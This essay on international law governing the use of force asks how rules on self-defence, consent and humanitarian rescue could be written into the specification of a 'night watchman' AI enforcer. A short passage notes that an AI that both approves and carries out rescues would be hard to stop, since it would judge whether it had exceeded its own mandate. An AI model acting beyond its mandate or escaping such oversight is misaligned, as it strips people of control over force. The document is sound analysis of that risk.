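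The British judge Robert Jennings gave the best argument for a broader right of self-defence. He wrote in a dissent that if the UN would not use force to protect a victim, it was dangerous to define self-defence so strictly that the victim could not use force either. *Plugging the Gap* (Zweifach 2013) cites his dissent alongside later criticism of the Charter's approach as "impracticably restrictive". Jennings's argument depends on the Security Council's weakness, so a reliable AI enforcer would answer much of it. But victims would still have to put up with harm below the threshold of an armed attack, such as the arming of rebels, unless the enforcer responded to that too.

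Lawyers who accept self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun usually start from the Caroline affair. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying the rebels, and an American died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

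Strict readers of Article 51 argue that it permits self-defence only if an armed attack "occurs". An attack leaves evidence that other governments can inspect, but a neighbour's intentions usually do not. If fear of an attack justifies striking first, the neighbour also has a reason to strike sooner. Broad readers point out that the "inherent" right of self-defence is older than the Charter, and they doubt that any government would wait for a nuclear missile to land before responding.

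Many governments seem willing to tolerate a first strike against an army massed at the border, but not one against a danger that is years away. In June 1967 Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed a strait to Israeli shipping. Soviet attempts to have the UN condemn Israel failed. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, and the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. Alliances also influenced both votes.

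Some governments have since loosened the meaning of "imminent". The legal scholar Noura Erakat argues that the Obama administration loosened it by justifying drone strikes as self-defence against attacks whose time and place it could not know. The administration carried out 53 strikes in its first year, more than its predecessor had in eight years. In *Was the Prohibition of the Use of Force Ever Operationally Binding*, Muharemović (2026) regards the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as stretching the term further, to cover a speculative threat.

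Webster's formula would suit an AI enforcer badly. A system with excellent surveillance might detect an invasion weeks ahead, while there was still a choice of means and time to deliberate. The formula would then forbid force when destroying a few fuel depots might be enough to stop the invasion, and allow it only once the tanks were moving. The specification would need a different test, perhaps based on how certain the attack was and whether the attacker had ignored a clear warning. The night watchman's proposed sequence, a warning followed by the destruction of weapons, fits such a test quite well.

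### Armed groups on another state's territory

Sometimes an armed group attacks a state from the territory of a neighbour that neither sent the group nor controls it. On the strict reading, the victim may strike the group there only with the neighbour's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. But Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack, and the United States and several of its allies infer from this that a victim may use force if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The Caroline affair was such a case, because the US government had not sponsored the Americans helping the Canadian rebels.

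Supporters of the broad reading argue that without it an armed group could attack from a safe refuge indefinitely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council referred to the right of self-defence even though al-Qaeda was not a state. Opponents object that the host state is bombed although it has attacked nobody, and that the state bombing it decides for itself whether the host has done enough to stop the group. In practice, strong states use the doctrine to justify force in weak ones, and Muharemović reports that the Global South largely rejects it.

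The most important test was in Syria. In September 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State there, a jihadist group that held large parts of Syria and Iraq. Iraq had asked for help against attacks from the Syrian side. The Syrian government said it would cooperate against terrorism but would treat strikes not coordinated with it as aggression. The United States told the Security Council that Syria could not and would not deal with the group. Germany and Belgium relied on a narrower argument, that Syria had lost control of the territory where the strikes took place. Their version would be easier to put into a specification, because outsiders can check who controls a town more easily than whether a government is trying hard enough.

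In November 2015, after attacks in Paris, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2249. It called on states to take "all necessary measures" in the territory Islamic State held and required them to comply with international law, but it did not authorise force, so supporters and opponents of strikes there could both cite it. Monica Hakimi, an American international lawyer, argues in *The Jus Ad Bellum's Regulatory Form* (2018) that the Council regulates force partly through decisions like this, which condone a particular operation without formally authorising it. *Condoning the Use of Force*, a reply to Hakimi, agrees that states value such endorsements but disputes what the Council is endorsing. It discusses similar resolutions or statements on Liberia, Mali and Yemen. If Hakimi is right, part of the law on force consists of political decisions about single operations, which nobody could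 have derived from a general text beforehand.

### Consent

The Charter has no article on consent. The Court held in the Nicaragua case that a government may invite foreign troops to help it keep order, but its opponents may not. It is therefore essential to know who the government is, which is often unclear when a country most needs foreign troops.

On 3 March 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea, Russia's ambassador showed the Security Council a letter in which Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's elected president, asked for Russian forces. Yanukovych had fled after mass protests, and parliament had voted to remove him without following the constitution's impeachment procedure. A year later Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, who had lost his capital to the Houthi movement, asked the Gulf states to intervene, and a Saudi-led coalition began bombing within days. Few governments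 accepted Yanukovych's invitation as valid, but the Council reaffirmed Hadi's legitimacy.

A rule that only a government in effective control may invite troops would have invalidated both Hadi's request in Yemen and Yanukovych's in Ukraine. A rule based on who last lawfully held office would have given both requests some support, though Ukraine's constitution left the admission of foreign forces to parliament. The cases differed mainly in that most governments still recognized Hadi as president, while most had begun dealing with Ukraine's new leaders. An AI enforcer that relied on recognition would in effect be counting other governments' political choices.

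Some lawyers would avoid the problem by barring both sides in a civil war from inviting foreign troops to fight the other. They argue that a people should decide for itself who governs it, and that foreign armies often keep a hated ruler in power. Others would let a recognised government invite help until it falls. They reply that under the stricter rule a rebellion, perhaps one armed by foreigners, would deprive a government of help when it most needed it. Both arguments have merit, and governments have mostly followed the more permissive rule.

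States can also give consent in advance by treaty. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey, if they could not act together, to each "take action" to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. In July 1974 officers backed by the Greek military government overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. The coup's leaders lost power within days and the president was back in office by December, but Turkish troops still hold about a third of the island. The treaty did not specify whether "action" included force, or when it had to end. A treaty in which states gave an AI enforcer standing consent would need to specify both.

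### Rescue from mass killing

No provision of the Charter allows a state to invade another to save its inhabitants. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Whither International Law After Iran and Venezuela?* (2026), the vast majority of international lawyers conclude that no state or coalition may do so without the Security Council's authorisation. The minority cites the UN's purposes, which include human rights, and a few past interventions that it regards as evidence of a customary exception.

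Three of these took place in the 1970s. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began mass killings in East Pakistan, and about ten million people fled to India. India armed the Bengali resistance and invaded in December, and within two weeks East Pakistan had become Bangladesh. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Tanzania drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in April 1979, several months after his army seized a strip of Tanzanian land.

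All three invasions ended atrocities, but humanitarian rescue was not the main legal argument for any of them. India told the Security Council that it wanted to relieve the suffering in East Bengal, but it also cited Pakistan's air raids and the burden of the refugees. Vietnam and Tanzania claimed self-defence and said that local rebels had overthrown the two dictators. Other governments gave little support to a humanitarian exception. The General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal in the war between India and Pakistan. It also demanded Vietnam's withdrawal from Cambodia, and for years it let the government that Vietnam had overthrown keep Cambodia's UN seat. Tanzania escaped similar treatment, probably because Amin had plainly attacked first and had few allies left. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the law contains a humanitarian exception, but they strongly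 suggest that a strict rule can forbid the only available rescue.

The clearest humanitarian claim came in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority. NATO did not seek authorisation because Russia and China would have vetoed it. The Council had adopted three resolutions on Kosovo under Chapter VII, but none permitted force. Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution demanding that it stop. The vote gave NATO political support but not legal permission. An independent commission later called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". Muharemović quotes this phrase and notes that no customary exception followed. In April 2000 the Group of 77, an association of more than 130 developing countries, expressly rejected a right of humanitarian intervention.

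Even the claim that the bombing was legitimate depends on disputed facts. Roughly 2,000 people had died in the Kosovo conflict before March 1999. Most of the killing and the expulsion of more than 800,000 people came after NATO's campaign started. NATO's defenders say that Belgrade had already planned the expulsions and that the refugees returned only because NATO won. Critics say that the bombing triggered the disaster it was supposed to prevent. To choose between these accounts, a judge would have to know what would have happened without the bombing.

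The case for a strict ban, made in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's commentary, is that almost every invader claims good intentions and that the ban on war between states prevents more suffering than rescues do. The commentary adds that whether unilateral interventions do more good than harm is hotly contested. The case for an exception is that the law protects the killers if it requires a neighbour who can stop a genocide to stand aside when the Security Council will not act.

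"Illegal but legitimate" is a third answer. The rule stays strict, but other governments decline to punish a rescuer they think was justified. This works only because rescuers can break the rule first and be excused later. An AI enforcer that blocked every unauthorised invasion would have stopped Indian troops at the border in 1971, before anyone could excuse them. The night watchman is itself supposed to prevent genocide, which would make rescue by neighbours largely unnecessary. But its drafters would then have to write down in advance when it may intervene, because they could not rely on others to excuse it afterwards.

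### Libya and the limits of permission

In 2005 UN members agreed that the Security Council should be prepared to act, case by case, when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. This principle, the responsibility to protect, left the Council to decide whether to use force. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

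NATO aircraft stopped the advance within days but kept attacking for seven months. They struck command centres and troops far from the cities first under threat, while France and Qatar sent weapons to the rebels. In October NATO planes hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled, and rebels killed him. Russia and China complained that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into a war for regime change, and cited Libya when resisting measures against Syria.

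NATO's answer was that civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi held power and was willing to shell towns, so weakening his army everywhere was a way of protecting them. The Council's wording allows that reading. It ruled out a foreign occupation force but not regime change, and it set no end date. An instruction to achieve a broad goal by all necessary means can cover almost anything that helps achieve it. An AI enforcer told to "prevent genocide" would have the same latitude unless its specification also limited the means and defined when the job was finished.

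### How Russia reused Kosovo

When Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, President Putin cited what he called the Kosovo precedent. Kosovo had declared independence in 2008 without Serbia's permission but with American and British support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that the declaration did not violate international law. Putin argued that Crimea was doing the same thing, and that its Russian-speaking population needed protection from the new authorities in Kyiv.

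Kosovo and Crimea differ on nearly every relevant point. Years of violence preceded NATO's bombing of Kosovo, whereas international monitors found no mass violence against Russian speakers in Crimea. The UN administered Kosovo for almost nine years before its declaration of independence, and none of the intervening states annexed it. In Crimea, Russian troops seized the regional parliament, a referendum followed less than three weeks later, and Russia annexed the territory within two days of the vote. The Court had also declined to say whether Kosovo had a right to secede, and had distinguished Kosovo's declaration from those connected with an unlawful use of force.

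Still, NATO's intervention made Putin's argument easier to make. Western governments had said that Kosovo was a special case, but they had never agreed on criteria that would distinguish it from Crimea. In 2022 Russia again used humanitarian language, claiming that Ukraine was committing genocide in the Donbas. The Court said that March that it had seen no evidence to support the claim.

### Four versions of the rule

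Suppose that the drafters of an AI enforcer's specification are choosing between four versions of the rule on when a state may use force abroad without the territorial state's consent:

- Version A allows force only in response to an armed attack by a state, or with Security Council authorisation.
- Version B also allows force against an imminent attack.
- Version C adds force against an armed group whose host state is unwilling or unable to stop it.
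- Version D adds the rescue of people from mass killing.

All four require force to be necessary and proportionate. In the table, "Facts" means that the verdict depends more on what happened, or would have happened, than on which rule is chosen.

| Case | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India in East Pakistan, 1971 | Facts: who attacked first? | As A | As A | Allowed |
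| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978 | Facts: could Vietnam have stopped the raids without taking the country? | As A | As A | Allowed |
| NATO over Kosovo, 1999 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Facts: was mass killing under way or about to begin? |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Strikes on Islamic State in Syria, 2014 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Facts: was Syria unwilling or unable? | Facts: as C, though the group's massacres might also be enough |

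Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December 1971, which looks like an armed attack, but Indian troops had already been crossing the border in November. The Khmer Rouge had killed thousands of Vietnamese villagers in raids, so Vietnam clearly had some right of self-defence. It is less clear that defending the border required occupying all of Cambodia. Version D would have allowed Vietnam to overthrow the Khmer Rouge, but would not obviously have covered the ten-year occupation that followed.

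The verdict on Iraq assumes that the Council had not authorised the invasion. Washington and London argued that resolutions from 1990 and later gave them permission, an argument most international lawyers rejected. The other exceptions would not have permitted the invasion either. Possessing banned weapons would not have shown that Iraq was about to use them, there was no good evidence that Iraq was sheltering a group about to attack, and Saddam Hussein's worst massacres had taken place in 1988 and 1991, more than a decade before the invasion. Even the most permissive of the four versions would have forbidden the invasion, so a badly drafted exception did not cause it.

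Adding an exception for imminent attacks changes none of the five verdicts, although it would matter for a case like Israel's strike in 1967. The humanitarian exception makes the largest difference, since it allows two invasions that ended enormous massacres. Nine of the twenty verdicts depend on disputed facts, which wording cannot settle.

The table also shows that a plausible-sounding case for using force can still be wrong, as it was for Iraq in 2003. Muharemović is therefore only partly right that the exceptions have become elastic enough to cover virtually anything. By 2026, as he argues, a government lawyer could construct a plausible-sounding case for almost any use of force. But the exceptions provide cover mainly because no one with authority over a great power decides whether its claim is true.

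### Police officers in Taiwan

All four versions depend on agreement about which territories are states. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked about Chinese police making arrests in Taiwan, whose statehood is disputed. A 1933 treaty among states in the Americas gives the usual criteria for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Taiwan appears to meet them all. But only about a dozen governments recognise it, the UN does not admit it, and its own government has never formally declared a state separate from China.

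If Taiwan is a state, the police operation is a clear violation of its sovereignty, and probably a use of force if the officers are armed. The operation may still be too small to count as an armed attack, in which case Taiwan could resist the officers on its own soil but other countries could not use force to help it. If Taiwan is part of China, the officers are enforcing domestic law, and a foreign government that helps Taiwan resist may be the one breaking the rules. An enforcer that applied any of the four versions perfectly could reach opposite results, depending on whether its drafters had counted Taiwan as a state.

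One solution would be to protect lines instead of states. The specification could forbid either side from sending armed personnel across the Taiwan Strait without the consent of the other side's authorities, and add that this implies nothing about Taiwan's status. The 1970 declaration already protects some demarcation lines in this way, but Beijing accepts no such line in the strait and would probably see the clause as a disguised recognition of Taiwan's independence.

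The night-watchman post suggests that an explicit exception for Taiwan might be necessary to persuade China to join, though its author would regret it. The exception would make the rule clear, but it would leave about 23 million people unprotected from the kind of invasion the watchman is meant to prevent. The post also considers separate American and Chinese watchmen that oversee each other, but leaves open what would happen if the American one tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to protect the invasion.

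### Would a trusted judge solve the problem?

Narrow rules forbid rescues that many people approve of, while broad rules give aggressors a pretext. The commenter on the night-watchman post who hoped that an AI might judge impartially thought such a judge would allow "more fuzzy rules". People could then adopt something like Version D without letting every government decide for itself whether a massacre was under way.

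Lawyers have had a similar argument about human judges. Waxman's *Regulating Resort to Force* (2013) examines the form of the law on force rather than its content. In Hakimi's summary, some lawyers want clear, rigid rules that leave little discretion, while others prefer flexible standards that weigh the circumstances of each case. Corten (2013) replied that even advocates of bright lines accept grey zones and some balancing. That seems right, since applying even the rigid-looking Version A to Cambodia means judging whether Vietnam's response was proportionate.

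A trusted judge would help a great deal with pretexts. The claims about Crimea and the Donbas failed on the evidence, so an honest judge who applied Version D would have rejected them. Such a judge could also have settled some of the factual disputes in the table, such as which army crossed the Indian border first. The Kosovo precedent would have been of little use to Russia if it had expected to lose before a judge whose rulings were enforced.

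But better evidence would not settle every case. Even if a judge had known in March 1999 exactly how many people had died in Kosovo and what Belgrade was planning, the judge would still have had to decide how many expected deaths justify bombing a country, and how much risk to Serbian civilians is acceptable to save Albanian ones. Impartial people can disagree about that. The drafters could set a number in advance, but a government might then keep its killing just below it. If they left the matter to the judge, the judge would be making a political decision, and states would be agreeing to a rule without knowing its content.

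States would also need to predict the judge's decisions. The night watchman is supposed to keep the peace mostly by warning, and a warning deters best when a government knows beforehand what will bring a response. Published decisions would gradually make a vague standard clearer, as they do in national courts. But mass killings on the scale of Cambodia's have been rare, and the first decisions under a new standard might be among the most important.

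Getting states to trust a judge is harder than getting good judgement from one. In the Nicaragua case, twelve of fifteen judges at the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence, and the American judge was among the three who did not. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings. An AI system might or might not earn more trust than that court, but a state that expects to lose would still have a motive to deny that the judge is impartial.

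Permission to use force can also be hard to withdraw. Once the Council had authorised force in Libya, Russia and China could not end the authorisation, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States could have vetoed any resolution to do so. An AI system that both approved rescues and carried them out would be even harder to stop, since it would also decide whether it had exceeded its own mandate. Drafters could reduce this danger by having a separate body approve each rescue and by giving every approval an expiry date. Those who wanted to continue an intervention would then have to persuade that body to renew it.

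## What happened when one state could enforce the rules alone?

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters off Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain suspected Albania and wanted the remaining mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. Albania would not consent to a sweep, but three weeks after the explosions the Royal Navy swept the channel while an aircraft carrier and several cruisers waited offshore.

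The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* went against both countries. By eleven votes to five, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions because its authorities had done nothing to warn the ships. They also held unanimously that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. They rejected Britain's arguments that the sweep was a way to secure evidence and that it was legitimate self-help. They saw the evidence argument as "a policy of force" that only the strongest states could use and that the law could not accept, however badly international institutions were working.

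The Corfu Channel judgment was not entirely hostile to the use of strength. Although Britain's minesweep was unlawful, the judges relied on the minefield it uncovered to establish what had hit the British ships. They also accepted Britain's conduct on 22 October 1946, when four warships passed through the strait with their crews at action stations, partly to discourage Albania from firing on British ships as it had in May. Britain could show its strength while exercising its right of passage, but that strength gave it no right to investigate on Albanian territory. The lawful procedure, however, was hard to enforce. The Court later awarded Britain about £844,000 in damages, and Albania did not agree to a settlement until 1992.

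An AI enforcer that swept channels for Albania as readily as for Britain would answer part of the Court's objection. It would still need Albania's consent, or some other legal basis, to search Albanian waters.

### The case for a single enforcer

In *Peace Through Law* (1944), Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, made the theoretical case for concentrating force. He thought law works by attaching coercive sanctions to wrongs. Inside a country, the community reserves force for itself and uses it through courts and police. International law left each state to judge and punish wrongs against itself, which Kelsen compared to the blood feud. His ideal solution was a world federal state with its own armed forces.

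Kelsen did not expect governments to accept a world state soon, so he recommended starting with a court that could hear any dispute between states, whether or not the accused state agreed. He argued that national legal systems had developed courts long before legislatures or a central police. He thought the League of Nations had failed partly because it put a political council at its centre instead of a court. An international police force would come later, since it could do little until states had largely disarmed.

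The founders of the UN did not take Kelsen's advice and gave the central role to another political council. The night-watchman proposal also departs from his sequence, because it would create an overwhelming police force first and only sketches a procedure for disputes.

The most serious attempt to create a single enforcer was a plan to control nuclear weapons. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented it to the UN in June 1946 through the financier Bernard Baruch. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to processing plants, and inspect the rest. A state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

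The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. It proposed a treaty that would have banned nuclear weapons, required states to destroy them within three months, and left the veto intact. Under Baruch's plan, the Americans would have kept their bombs throughout the transition while everyone else gave up the chance to build any. Western governments would have had a majority in the new authority and in the vote on punishment. Foreign inspectors would have travelled freely in the Soviet Union, a closed country that was secretly building its own bomb. The United States would not disarm in return for a promise it could not check.

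Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, disliked the clause on punishment. If a great power seized the nuclear plants on its territory, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier. He expected the clause to guarantee a Soviet refusal and add very little. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan, which would have limited the veto, then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

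A treaty to build a night watchman would run into the same problem of timing. The country with the most advanced AI would be asking its rivals to stop their own work and trust a system that it had largely built. If the system could disarm a great power without a war, Acheson's objection would be much weaker, but Moscow's objection that its opponents would control the punishment would be stronger.

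The American political scientist Inis Claude identified a different difficulty in *Swords into Plowshares* (1956). Under collective security, all states promise to act together against any state that attacks another. Claude pointed out that this can work only if power is spread widely enough for the rest to overcome any violator. In a world of six or seven roughly equal powers, each has reason to fear the others combined. If one or two states are far stronger than everyone else, no coalition can credibly threaten them, and the system protects weak states only from each other.

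Kelsen and Claude did not quite contradict each other, because Kelsen's police force would belong to the whole community, whereas Claude assumed that states would keep their own armies. An AI enforcer would fit Kelsen's scheme only if no single state controlled it. By Claude's test, it would be the worst possible case, because no coalition could overcome it if it broke the rules.

### What the threat of acting alone does to a vote

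After 1990 the Security Council suddenly began to agree far more often. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) offered an explanation that does not assume the members had come to want the same things. He used game theory to study how a superpower bargains with states that have different aims and a veto. An outside option is what a state can do without the Council's approval, either alone or with an ally. A superpower with a good outside option can win approval for policies that others would otherwise veto.

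In a simplified example with invented numbers, policy towards a troublesome government can fall anywhere from 0, where the Council does nothing, to 10, where it does everything the superpower wants. The veto-holder whose consent is hardest to get prefers 3. The superpower makes the proposal, and each side's loss is the distance between the result and the point it prefers.

Suppose first that the superpower cannot act alone. The veto-holder loses 3 if nothing happens, so it will accept any policy within 3 points of its favourite. The superpower therefore proposes 6, and the Council approves it.

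Now suppose that the superpower can reach 8 alone, with an added loss of 1 from spending, casualties and damaged relations. Its total loss would be 3, including 2 for the remaining distance. That is less than the loss of 4 it would suffer at 6, so its threat to act alone is believable. The veto-holder can no longer choose between 6 and nothing, because it gets 8 even if it refuses. It may as well approve 8, although its loss there is 5 and it would have preferred that nobody act.

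| What the superpower can do alone | Its total loss if it acts alone | Is the threat believable? | The most the Council will approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 6 |
| Reach 8 at a cost of 1 | 3 | Yes, since 6 would mean a loss of 4 | 8 |
| Reach 8 at a cost of 3 | 5 | No | 6 |
| Reach 10 at no cost | 0 | Yes | 10 |

The superpower gains from approval too, because it avoids the burden of acting alone. If the veto-holder could make the only offer, it would propose 7, which is as good for the superpower as acting alone. Real bargaining would probably end between 7 and 8. This fits Voeten's finding that the agreements usually differ from the superpower's favourite point.

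On this account, a vote in favour partly reflects the superpower's strength, so governments that cite it as proof of the world's consent are claiming too much. Thompson sees more value in approval in *Coercion Through IOs*. He argues that powerful states take their plans to the Council because its members have varied interests, so its involvement informs foreign leaders and their publics about the coercing state's intentions and the consequences of its policy. That is plausible when the members could have refused with little harm to themselves. The better the superpower's alternatives to Council approval, the less anyone can learn from the members' consent.

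In 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the United States prepared to bomb Syria, whose government Russia had been protecting with its veto. Within weeks, this threat led the two powers to agree that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) treats this as a familiar case of Voeten's outside options. The Council then unanimously endorsed the disarmament plan but did not authorise force if Syria cheated. President Obama had doubted that Congress would support the strikes, so his threat was not very strong, and Russia conceded much less than regime change.

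The last row of the table describes an AI enforcer that can impose any result without any loss to itself. A council asked to approve its operations would approve whatever it intended to do. The council's approval would matter only if the enforcer were built so that it could not act without that approval, in which case it would have no outside option.

### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the best-known case in which the United States asked the Security Council for approval, failed to get it and went ahead. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply with its disarmament obligations and warned of "serious consequences". The American ambassador assured other members that the resolution did not automatically permit the use of force. In early 2003 the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain sought a second resolution.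 France and Russia said they would veto it, and the sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed anyway. They withdrew the draft, and the invasion began on 20 March.

The United States and Britain argued that Resolution 1441, adopted in 2002, had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation for a coalition to free Kuwait by force. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) calls this argument weak, since Resolution 1441 authorised nothing, and notes that the invading governments' own advisers had warned that it was doubtful. The claim that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons also turned out to be false. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, later said that the invasion did not conform with the Charter. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqis.

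Under the simple model, France and Russia should have approved an invasion they could not prevent. But a veto-holder in the model is indifferent between approving 8 and having 8 happen without its approval, so even a small reason to refuse is enough. There were several reasons to refuse in this case. French voters opposed the war, a refusal made it harder for Washington to recruit allies and share the expense, and a vote in favour would have set a precedent. Refusing also denied the invasion the appearance of legality, even though the Council could not stop it. Two months later, the Council adopted Resolution 1483, which recognised the United States and the United Kingdom as the occupying powers and lifted most sanctions on Iraq, but did not endorse the invasion.

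### Was the unipolar world peaceful?

International relations scholars call a world with only one great power unipolar. Most of them expected such a world to be peaceful, according to Monteiro, a Yale political scientist who disagreed. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for anyone to challenge, which removed the great-power rivalry that had caused the worst wars. *Get Real! Chicago IR guys out in force* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, explains that Wohlforth mainly asked whether unipolarity would last, whereas Monteiro asked whether it was peaceful.

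Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* counts the United States as being at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War. He blames two mechanisms. If the superpower withdraws from a region, it no longer restrains the states there. If it stays involved, it comes into conflict with weaker states that resist its demands. During the Cold War, such states could usually find a protector in the rival bloc. Without one, they have a strong motive to seek nuclear weapons, and the superpower has a motive to attack before they succeed.

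The count is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the thirteen years come from the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, and counting years gives an occupation the same weight as a war between great powers, which never happened in this period. The count also combines wars that enforced the rules with wars that broke them, and the same military lead made both kinds easier. The Security Council authorised the war over Kuwait, which enforced the ban on conquest, and most governments accepted the attack on Afghanistan as self-defence. The bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo and the invasion of Iraq had neither justification.

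If an AI enforcer could destroy any weapons programme, resisting states would have no reason to race for a bomb, though they might try to resist by other means, such as a rival AI. Monteiro's other mechanism, in which the dominant power leaves a region and the states there fight each other, would depend on whether the AI could withdraw from a region and who could order it to.

### How a hegemon treats the law

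A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the rest that it can largely set the terms on which states deal with one another. In *Hegemonic International Law* (2001), the American lawyer Detlev Vagts asked what international law would look like if it openly served such a state. It would fit poorly with the equality of states, on which most of international law rests. The hegemon would avoid treaties that restricted it as much as others, read the rule against intervention loosely, and expect other states to treat its practice as law. The broad versions of self-defence that the United States has promoted since 2001 fit this description fairly well.

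The United States has also exempted itself from institutions that might judge it. In 1985, with the Nicaragua case under way, it withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia because it feared that the new International Criminal Court might prosecute American personnel. The Security Council gave way within two weeks and asked the court not to open investigations for a year into peacekeepers from countries that had not joined its treaty. The United States got this exemption renewed once but dropped its request for another renewal in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib made the exemption hard to defend.

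But states that are not hegemons also avoid international judges. Arab News' *The world's silent majority for international cooperation* points out that four of the five permanent members of the Security Council have not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. China, France and Russia are in this group with the United States, which leaves the United Kingdom as the only permanent member that has accepted it.

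The legal scholar Nico Krisch argued in *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005) that a dominant state can replace international law with its own. The United States, for example, has penalised foreign companies for trading with countries it dislikes and has graded other governments each year on how they fight the drug trade, applying American statutes to people who had no say in them. But Krisch also explained why hegemons do not abandon international law altogether. Law makes their dominance easier to maintain and longer-lasting, because other states resist less when they think the rules bind the strong to some extent, and a law that simply followed the hegemon's wishes would lose that advantage.

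Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) describes inequality as part of the legal order. Since 1815 the great powers have repeatedly written their own privileges into it, and the veto is the clearest example. The same order has also denied some states its full protection, first as "uncivilised" and later as outlaws or rogues. Iraq was treated this way in the 1990s, with sanctions, inspections and occasional bombing. An AI enforcer's specification could reproduce both kinds of inequality by listing some states that the AI may not act against and others that it watches more closely than the rest.

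### Venezuela, January 2026

The American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 is close to Krisch's idea of domestic law displacing international law. American prosecutors had indicted the president of another country, and the armed forces carried out the arrest with strikes on his capital. In the preceding months, the United States had attacked boats in the Caribbean and justified the attacks as self-defence against "narco-terrorism". Völkerrechtsblog recounts that after the raid, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "not an invasion", and the ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, denied any war or occupation. But President Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

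The United States could have made a legal argument, even a poor one. When it invaded Panama in December 1989 and seized General Manuel Noriega, who also faced American drug charges, it told the Security Council that it was defending its citizens under Article 51. In 2026 it sent the Council no such report. Alexianu found only one reference to Article 51, a passing remark by Waltz in a television interview. Rubio again used the language of law enforcement at a Senate hearing on 28 January.

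The Council held an emergency meeting but took no action. A representative speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, condemned an "act of aggression". Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay said the operation breached basic principles of international law. UN human rights experts called it "grave" and "deliberate", according to DW's *Iran war* (2026), and Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the law of the jungle was replacing the rule of law. The Hungarian Institute of International Affairs' *The Future of U.S. Global Power in a Multipolar World* records that the UN's human rights chief also condemned it.

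America's allies were much more careful. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that his country would "shed no tears" for Maduro's government and reaffirmed his support for international law. The Greek prime minister said that this was not the time to comment on legality. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the legal question complex. The European Union insisted that states must uphold the Charter but did not name any that had failed to, and the African Union's statement did not mention the United States. Argentina, Israel and Paraguay openly supported the American action.

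From reactions like these, a Völkerrechtsblog post concludes that the most common response was apparent indifference, unlike the loud argument before the invasion of Iraq. But the compilation that Alexianu used counted far more critics than neutrals or supporters. Any such assessment depends heavily on how one classifies mild statements, and the post appeared only twelve days after the raid. The post's description fits wealthy US allies better than Latin America or Asia. But those allies include the governments most able to penalize the United States, and they chose not to.

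Maduro's removal did not bring his opponents to power. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes a questionable "transition" to other powerful figures in the same regime. Most Venezuelans abroad supported the operation, but if its purpose was to free Venezuelans from an oppressive government, capturing Maduro did not achieve it.

### Iran, February 2026

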